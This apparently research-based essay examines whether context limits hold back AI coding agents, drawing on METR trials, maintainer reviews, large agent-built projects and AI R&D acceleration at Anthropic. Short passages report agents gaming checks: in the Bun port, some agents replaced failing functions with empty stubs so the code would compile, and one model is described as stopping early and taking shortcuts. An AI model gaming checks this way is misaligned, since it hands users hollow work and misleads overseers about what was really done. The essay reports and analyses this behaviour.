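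Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. For models without this mode, deleting earlier turns helped, as restarting did for the stuck agents in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers then gave the leading models of 2025 many words in a single turn to find the largest number of words they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed only 120 despite its million-token window.

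Adding numbers is much simpler than programming, and Sinha and colleagues did not allow for an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes. A coding agent can often do this because software tests reveal some of its errors. They did find self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one on web shopping. Still, if reasoning removes self-conditioning, it is probably a smaller problem for current coding agents than for those of 2024.

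METR's records of failed attempts also suggest that the context window was not the limiting factor. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures by GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1 into types.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
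| Other | 1 | 1 |

Running out of context is not one of the failure types, so it can explain at most the one "other" failure for each model, unless it caused failures classified under another type. An agent that repeats a failed command may have lost track of the first attempt, or it may have seen the attempt and repeated it anyway. Such repetition had become rare by o1, and half of o1's failures came from giving up too early.

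### Tasks that need little background

A serious objection to all this evidence is that METR's tasks may be too self-contained to reveal a context limit. Converting a data format might take an hour and require a few example files, while an hour-long bug fix in a large product may draw on months of experience with its code. If agents lack that experience, tasks that don't require it won't reveal the problem.

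METR largely agrees. It describes its tasks as self-contained and compares a two-hour horizon to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than what someone who knows the project could do. Kwa lists this isolation as one way the tasks differ from real work. METR also found that its outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, so background knowledge matters a lot for people.

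METR's tasks test memory within a session. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what has already failed. An agent that lost track of its work would do badly on such tasks, and agents have improved greatly at them.

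But even the longest tasks may not fill a current context window. At Epoch AI's figure of 100,000 tokens per six-hour day of human work, a 30-hour task takes 500,000 tokens, though an agent's record of it could be much longer. Either way, METR's suite provides little evidence about what happens when the work itself runs to several million tokens.

Growth in time horizons is good evidence that large gains on self-contained software tasks did not require a larger context window. Given this objection, it is much weaker evidence that the same is true of work that depends on long experience with a project.

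Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) and expected agents to reach that level between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They chose a month partly because new employees have learned enough about their workplace by then to become useful, and they suggested that an agent with a one-month horizon might acquire context the same way. No task in METR's suite is long enough to test that suggestion, and none requires an agent to learn from colleagues.

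## Comparisons with professional engineers

METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers on the same issues. An agent in a fresh session is similarly unfamiliar with the project, so some of its disadvantage against professional engineers may come from that unfamiliarity rather than a lack of skill.

### The newcomer's extra hour

The range of 5 to 18 comes from a very small experiment. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two, which made six tasks. They recorded how long the maintainers needed for each task, had contractors attempt four of them, and ran three models from 2024 on all six. Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a colleague's work. A score of 1 meant they could merge the change (accept it into the project) as it stood, 0.75 meant they could merge it despite small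 flaws, 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first, and 0 meant it needed fundamental rework.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small task split off from a larger issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Script that could not save a chart | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.88 |
| Comments to add in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0.02 |
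| Change to a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |

The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers on each of the four issues. They seem to have needed a roughly fixed amount of time to learn their way around the code, rather than being slower throughout, so the ratio of their time to a maintainer's might be much smaller on a task that takes a maintainer a whole day. Four issues are too few to be sure, and a longer task could also require more knowledge of the project.

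The models' scores tracked the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. Three of the issues took a maintainer five minutes. The best model did very well on two of them, but in about 30 attempts no model managed the third, which required adding simple comments to ten files. The same things that slowed the contractors, as newcomers, also seem to have made the work hard for the models.

But contractors and models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, and one had to ask for an explanation of bootstrapping, a common statistical technique. The models knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the wider context of a real code base. An agent can therefore skip part of the newcomer's extra hour, and it reads much faster than a person. The models were also weak by current standards. The best, o1, had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it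 would probably have failed the two slowest issues even if they had required no knowledge of the project.

### Tasks that are new to everyone

Engineers have no head start when they are compared with agents on unfamiliar problems. In 2024, the RE-Bench benchmark gave AI agents and human experts equal time on difficult machine learning research tasks. The agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had longer, so the experts gained more from the extra time. They may have benefited from remembering what they had learned in the first hours, or from being better at choosing what to try next. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

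The result is now mostly of historical interest. RE-Bench tasks are eight hours long, and the leading models' time horizons have since passed eight hours, so experts probably no longer outperform the models at that length.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a newer comparison. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model. Claude is asked to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

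Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and it warns against expecting the same gain in real training runs. The comparison with a person is more informative than the size of the speedup, though Anthropic is reporting on its own product. A researcher who kept working after those four to eight hours would presumably also have achieved more than a fourfold speedup.

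Even so, this is strong evidence that an agent can far outdo a professional on a demanding programming task that requires no knowledge of a project's history, as the parity claim would predict. But the task also requires little judgement, because Anthropic chose the goal, defined success and supplied checks that would catch mistakes. Engineers often have to work without any of these. The result therefore doesn't show whether missing knowledge or poor judgement would hold back an agent doing ordinary engineering.

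Context may even be an advantage for agents when the code is unfamiliar to everyone, because a model's window may hold more of it than an engineer can remember. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly, according to Anthropic, because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar material in mind at once. One engineer's estimate is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

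### Experienced developers with the tools of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite situation, in which the engineers knew the code extremely well. The 16 developers in this METR trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years and made about 1,500 changes each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, or about 11 million tokens at ten tokens a line, which is eleven times the context window of today's leading models.

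The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When allowed to use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Engineers' impressions of how much an agent helps them are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how long their tasks take.

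The developers' knowledge of their own projects may explain part of the slowdown. Before each task, they rated their experience with that type of work and how far they could rely on memory alone. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do without consulting much documentation. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence because they collected the ratings for only about half of the tasks.

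Familiarity can have this effect however good the AI is, because a developer who already knows the answer may take as long to explain the problem as to fix it. But the developers also said that the AI lacked knowledge they relied on. One compared it to a new contributor and complained that it made edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a certain line had to stay for an unusual backward-compatibility case, and found this kind of knowledge very hard to convey to the model.

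The AI was more useful where the developers knew less. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) for the first time, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Cursor showed another developer a test function in his own project that he had not known existed.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all reported having to modify its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Some suggestions may have failed because the model didn't know the project, but others were probably just bad code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including familiarity, unwritten knowledge and unreliable output, but they warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about any one of them.

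The trial compared engineers who could use AI with engineers who could not, rather than agents with engineers, so the developer's knowledge was available either way. The slowdown suggests that using the tools of early 2025, including passing on some of that knowledge and correcting the results, took these developers more time than it saved.

### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to the time either group took.

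METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. More developers refused to take part than before, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

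This can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours without it but two hours with it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial would show no saving. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

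There were other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) uses differences between tasks and developers to explore how large the hidden effect might be. The estimated speedup ranges from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer, and the combined estimate of 20% deliberately uses high-end values. But no reanalysis can measure the time saved on tasks developers never submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, while the fuller account of the trial calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

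If AI now helps the returning developers, it can help even people who know their projects well. They had presumably known those projects for even longer by the second trial, so their advantage in knowledge over the AI had not shrunk. Better models and tools must have made up for it, or the developers must have learned to use them better.

The new developers' results also don't support the idea that familiarity was the main obstacle. Some of their projects were smaller and less mature, so an engineer's accumulated knowledge should matter less and AI should help more. Instead, the estimated saving was smaller. This is only weak evidence against the idea, however, because the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely and missing tasks may have affected the groups differently.

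### Passing the tests and passing review

An agent's code can do as well as an engineer's on automated tests but much worse in a maintainer's review. The tests check how the code behaves in certain cases. A maintainer reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to the code) also considers whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program intact.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing tests, bad formatting and poor code quality. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few tasks.

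A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

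The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human-written changes, so some of their decisions were matters of taste. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with an acceptance rate of 34%, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

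METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after reviewers comment on it. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. All the models are at least a year old, so the rejection rate may well be lower for current ones.

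The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't properly fix the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for instance because they were too long or didn't follow the project's standards. Unfamiliarity with the project can't fully explain the poor quality, since all five models worked in the same harness on the same repositories, yet GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Better models apparently either pick up more of a project's standards from the code they read or write better code by default.

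Missing context can also make an agent fail the tests. OpenAI points out that the issues and changes in such benchmarks often came from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The written description may leave out something they agreed on, and the tests may accept only the solution they chose. Unfair tests seem to have been rare in METR's sample, though. The maintainers checked 27 issues where a solution had failed the tests and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

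Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares how projects treated fixes for slow software by coding agents and by people. Projects merged 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of the human ones. Much of this gap seems to come from people merging their own changes, which depends more on trust and access rights than on the code. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' fixes and 35% of the human ones. Among fixes that a reviewer had approved, projects merged 95% of the agents' and 96% of the human ones. Among fixes without approval, they merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of the human ones.

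A merge does not prove that a fix works, either. Nine of 30 merged fixes brought no significant gain on the main workload or made it slower, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour for inputs that their tests did not cover. An engineer with good judgement would measure the speed before and after the change, which takes no knowledge of the project's history. Yet only one agent fix in nine included a performance test.

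### Missing knowledge or poor judgement

Some of the engineers' advantages in these studies clearly come from context. An agent needs the project's history to know where an edit belongs, why an odd line must stay or what the maintainers agreed in a discussion. When an agent fails to measure whether a performance fix works, the cause looks more like poor judgement, because the agent already knows it is supposed to make the program faster. Code quality depends on both context and judgement, since an agent has to know a project's standards and recognise when its code falls short of them.

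Anthropic has tried to test judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

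Those moments favour the model, because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A model with success rates of 64% at detours and 20% elsewhere would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. This calculation is somewhat unfair to the model, because a good step is hard to improve on. The researchers may also have known things that were not in the session record, so missing context could explain some of the model's worse suggestions.

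None of these studies separates missing knowledge from poor judgement. The contractors and maintainers differed in how well they knew the code, and perhaps also in skill. METR's trials measured developers and AI tools working together. In its merge study, no agent received the background knowledge a maintainer has. Zhu and colleagues varied what an agent knew about earlier work, but no engineers attempted the same issues.

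In a better test, maintainers, contractors and agents would work on the same issues, and half of the contractors and half of the agents would get a briefing written by a maintainer. If the briefing brought the agents up to the maintainers' level, the parity claim would be right for that kind of work. If it helped the contractors much more than the agents, the agents would probably be worse at using the information, and more context alone would not make them as good as the engineers.

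## Long projects carried across many windows

Developers now use coding agents on projects too large for any context window. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, had 535,496 lines when agents began translating it into another programming language. At ten tokens a line, that is about 5.4 million tokens, and the agents wrote another 690 million tokens during the translation. They finished because they worked in many sessions and kept the state of the project in files.

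### Three large projects

The fullest account of a long project carried across many context windows is Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He moved it from the language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor, built a web browser.

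| | Bun port | C compiler | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines translated | 100,000 lines written | over 1 million lines written |
| Time | 11 days | two weeks | close to a week |
| Agents at once | up to 64 | 16 | hundreds |
| Cost | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 | not published |
| Human part | one engineer planned and supervised | one researcher built the tests and harness | engineers designed the agents' roles and instructions |

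The Bun port has the best result. It passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform, and Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any. He lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke afterwards), all since fixed. To check whether the port was in use, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the program file of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This shows that the port runs on many people's computers, but not how many bugs remain. Willison also noted that, as of July, Bun had not yet put the Rust version in a regular release.

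Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Nobody measured this, and the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them.

The C compiler works but has serious gaps. It can compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the code it produces is less efficient than what GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini calls the quality of the compiler's source code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM and Clang compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026).

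Cursor's browser was the least finished. Willison's comments, reposted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), describe a Google home page that looked mostly correct but had unstyled buttons, a huge plus icon and a garbled tab name. Lin also reports that agents moved Cursor's own code base from one interface framework to another over more than three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new version passed the automated tests but still needed careful review when he wrote. Another agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor merged that change.

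### How one session hands over to the next

Carlini's harness was a very simple loop that started a new session in a fresh container whenever the previous one ended, with no memory of earlier work. Each agent read the project's README and progress files, then saved a small text file to claim a task. When it finished, it merged its changes with those of the other agents and deleted the file. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system forced the second to choose another. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches, which compaction can lose.

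Cursor's first attempt at something similar failed. Its agents claimed tasks in one shared file, which they had to lock so that only one of them could change it at a time. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Carlini's method may have worked better because each task had its own file, so agents didn't have to wait for one another. When Cursor dropped the locks, the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes because none of them was in charge.

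Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which explored the code and wrote tasks, and workers, which each completed one task and ignored everything else. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin says periodic fresh starts are still necessary because agents drift from the goal or become too narrowly focused. This fits Tan and colleagues' experiment, in which stuck agents improved more after losing their history. A single agent had failed at the browser because the task overwhelmed it, according to a summary of Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases*.

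Sumner relied more on written rules. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long the memory for each field in Bun's data structures had to stay available, and recorded the answers in a table. An agent translating one of the 1,448 files could follow these two documents without knowing how other agents had translated theirs.

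The first draft took about two days and none of it worked, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner counted about 16,000 compiler errors. A workflow saved them to files, sorted them by module and divided them among 64 agents. Later workflows did the same with failing tests. Lists like these have an advantage over an agent's notes because software can regenerate them from the current code at any time. For example, a note that the network module works may be out of date, but rerunning the tests will show whether it still does.

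Sumner also deliberately gave some agents less context. Two reviewers checked each change, seeing only the change and not the author's reasoning. In one case the new code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that it freed memory a library was still using.

One of the regressions shows how a handover can fail even when the information is written down. An agent entered 64 as a placeholder for a number that should have been 2,048 and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The error reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. The comment was in the code, so a larger window would have helped only if a later agent had read that file and acted on it.

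### A clear target and an expert in charge

All three projects had unusually clear targets. The old version of Bun defined how the new one should behave, and its test suite made nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux alone. The tests are in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. Carlini had GCC and several compiler test suites. Browsers have public standards with their own tests, and Willison had earlier called such tests the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI. Lin does not say how much Cursor's agents used them.

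Carlini's work on compiling the Linux kernel shows how much an exact reference can help. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or small program. But the kernel was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as the reference, compiling most of the kernel with it and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and further rounds could narrow it down. Each agent could then look for different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

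A reader of *Why Software Automation Is Hard* asked for a project too hard to break into million-token pieces. The kernel could be divided, but the agents did not find out how. Carlini found a method, which needed a finished compiler to compare against.

Ordinary engineering projects seldom have such a reference. A team changing how an online shop charges tax has no finished version to check its work against, and may have to ask the accountants what they want. The Bun port avoided most decisions about what the software should do because Sumner asked for as few changes in behaviour as possible. According to Willison's summary, Lattner thinks AI is automating translation and rewriting, which makes design and stewardship more important.

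Sumner's knowledge also mattered. He had worked on Bun since 2021 and had translated code between languages by hand when he started it, which is why he chose to convert everything at once. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and corrected their instructions. For example, when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the failing functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The port is good evidence that an expert can give agents much of the context they lack through a few documents and close supervision, but not that the agents could have managed without him.

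The agents did worst in the later stages of the C compiler project, which probably resemble ordinary maintenance most closely. New features and fixes often broke existing features. Carlini added stricter automatic checks, but despite trying hard, he still could not fully fix several of the compiler's defects. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* predicts this kind of decay when agents lack a lasting understanding of the code.

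But the decay could also come from the models' lack of skill. Carlini gave the same project to earlier Claude models. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler, while Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. He thinks the compiler Opus 4.6 built is close to the limit of that model's abilities. Lin also found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused on long tasks, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

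### Correcting notes between sessions

Agents that depend on notes can also repeat the mistakes in them. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) describes a remedy the company calls dreaming. Between sessions, a model rereads an agent's notes and logs, corrects errors and reorganises what it keeps, without any change to the model's weights. Anthropic had released a product preview of this in May. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the preview can read up to 100 past sessions and writes a new set of notes while leaving the old one intact, so a bad revision need not destroy the earlier notes.

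Anthropic first looked at what different models choose to write down. Two of them played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that after about 10,000 steps, the older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Its notes filled 413 files with nearly a million characters, or almost 250,000 tokens at four characters a token. The newer model, Claude Fable 5, had won four badges and had ten files with about 43,000 characters, or about 11,000 tokens. Sonnet 3.7 once spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move in the game.

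Anthropic attributes Fable 5's advantage to recording only what the game would not show it again, such as strategies it had tried. That may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have won more badges with any notes, or none. Each model also had only one run, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. To isolate the effect of the notes, Anthropic would have to run one model many times with each set.

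A second Pokémon test comes closer to this. Claude had to cross a cave from west to east, but its notes wrongly put a building near the entrance on the eastern side of the cave. Each time it left the building, it proceeded as if it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same notes, and the model found and corrected the mistake by comparing them with the word-for-word log of the session. With the corrected notes, Claude reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. The starting notes were the same, so the correction is a good explanation for the difference, although this is a single example that Anthropic chose. The full log is also worth keeping, since the notes alone contained no sign of the error.

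The earlier Slay the Spire result also partly separates the effect of the notes from that of the model, because Anthropic compared each model with and without files. A1.ro's *Anthropic dezvăluie că inteligența artificială Claude poate „visa”* describes another test, in which Anthropic told models to record only their failures. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost much of the benefit of having a memory, while the weaker Sonnet 4.6 lost less. The content of the notes therefore matters even when the model stays the same, and stronger models seem to choose that content better than a fixed rule does.

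In the largest test, agents using Opus 5 worked over 128 successive sessions to build a wiki from about 350,000 internal documents, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Anthropic scored answers to 25 questions against a list of criteria. As the wiki grew, the share of criteria met by answers using only the wiki rose from 13% to 48%.

That increase measures how much the wiki improved, but it overstates the wiki's advantage over other methods. A model that searched the original documents met 53% of the criteria, more than with the finished wiki alone. With both, it met 61%, 8 percentage points more than with search alone, and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. A wiki seems to help more when an answer depends on several documents. Portfolio reports that on such questions about company mergers, Claude scored 87% with its own wiki and 73%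 with direct search.

None of these tests involved writing software. Rewriting notes can also do harm. Arize describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4 solved all 19 visual puzzles without any memory. After it had repeatedly condensed solutions to the same puzzles into general lessons, it solved only 54%. The solutions were correct, so the harm came from the rewriting. Dreaming could lose details in the same way, particularly if the model reworks its own summaries many times without returning to the original logs.

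### Unpublished failures

Sumner, Carlini and Lin all work for companies that sell coding agents, and such companies have little reason to publicise a failed project. Sumner did not expect the Bun port to work at first and set aside a week to try it. If he had given up after that week, outsiders might never have heard of it. Nobody knows how many similar projects have been attempted. If 30 teams tried and only the three that succeeded published, readers would see three successes out of three, when the real success rate was 10%.

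Published successes are better evidence about whether context limits are a bottleneck than about whether agents match engineers. One success is enough to show that agents can complete a project much larger than their context window. But an employer comparing agents with engineers needs to know how often agents succeed, and published successes don't show that.

This problem affects Carlini's project less because he gave the same task to successive Claude models and reported how the earlier ones fell short. If companies announced such projects before starting them and published every result, readers could at least count the failures.

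## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Companies that build coding agents also use them to build the next generation of models, which already provides some direct evidence on the take-off claim. If agents speed up AI research despite their context limits, these companies' models should be improving faster than before. Most records that would show this are secret, but in August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine many of its own.

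### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions of METR staff who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training, computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

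Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A well-specified task, such as making a training program faster without failing its checks, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR is less sure how far the speedup extends to work that is not well specified, such as choosing which of five research ideas should get the next six months of computing time.

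Progress may double in pace and then stay at that pace, so a doubling alone is not an intelligence explosion. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration but does not claim that an explosion has begun.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where a conclusion depended on removed evidence, but not what that evidence was. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

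Even after seeing the hidden material, METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. The assessment is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, but outsiders must take much of it on trust.

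### An estimate between 1.1 and 2.9

The main public evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so that models that took different tests can be compared. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

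The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how task difficulty is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so the size of a recent gain depends on how much harder the newer tasks are assumed to be. Other reasonable assumptions gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the index alone can't establish that the pace doubled. METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that Anthropic removed.

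The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers possible. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would probably make the 1.9 figure too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores may be misleading instead.

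METR also says that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which could make the later acceleration look considerably larger. Suppose the index rose by 28.5 points in the past year. That is 1.9 times as fast as an earlier pace of 15 points a year, but only 1.4 times as fast as a pace of 20, which would leave much less acceleration for AI to explain.

Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times with the release of Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these, labeled Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use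 it.

These internal models help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that, with only the public models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule that out. They make a lasting change more likely, but three models from a few months are a short record, and nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

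### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

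If progress is 2 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, AI's effect would be about 1.2 times if the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 times if it were 3 times the old one.

A change in how developers train models could also explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of a speedup in three of them, including its own index and METR's time horizons. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which think at length before they answer. These models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Researchers could have made this change without help from AI.

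The switch to reasoning models may explain some of the 1.9 figure, but probably not all of it. Roughly the first year of METR's comparison period came before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Slower progress in that year would lower the earlier pace and make the later one look faster by comparison. But METR's faster period begins eight months after that release, so the switch doesn't match the timing of the speedup very well.

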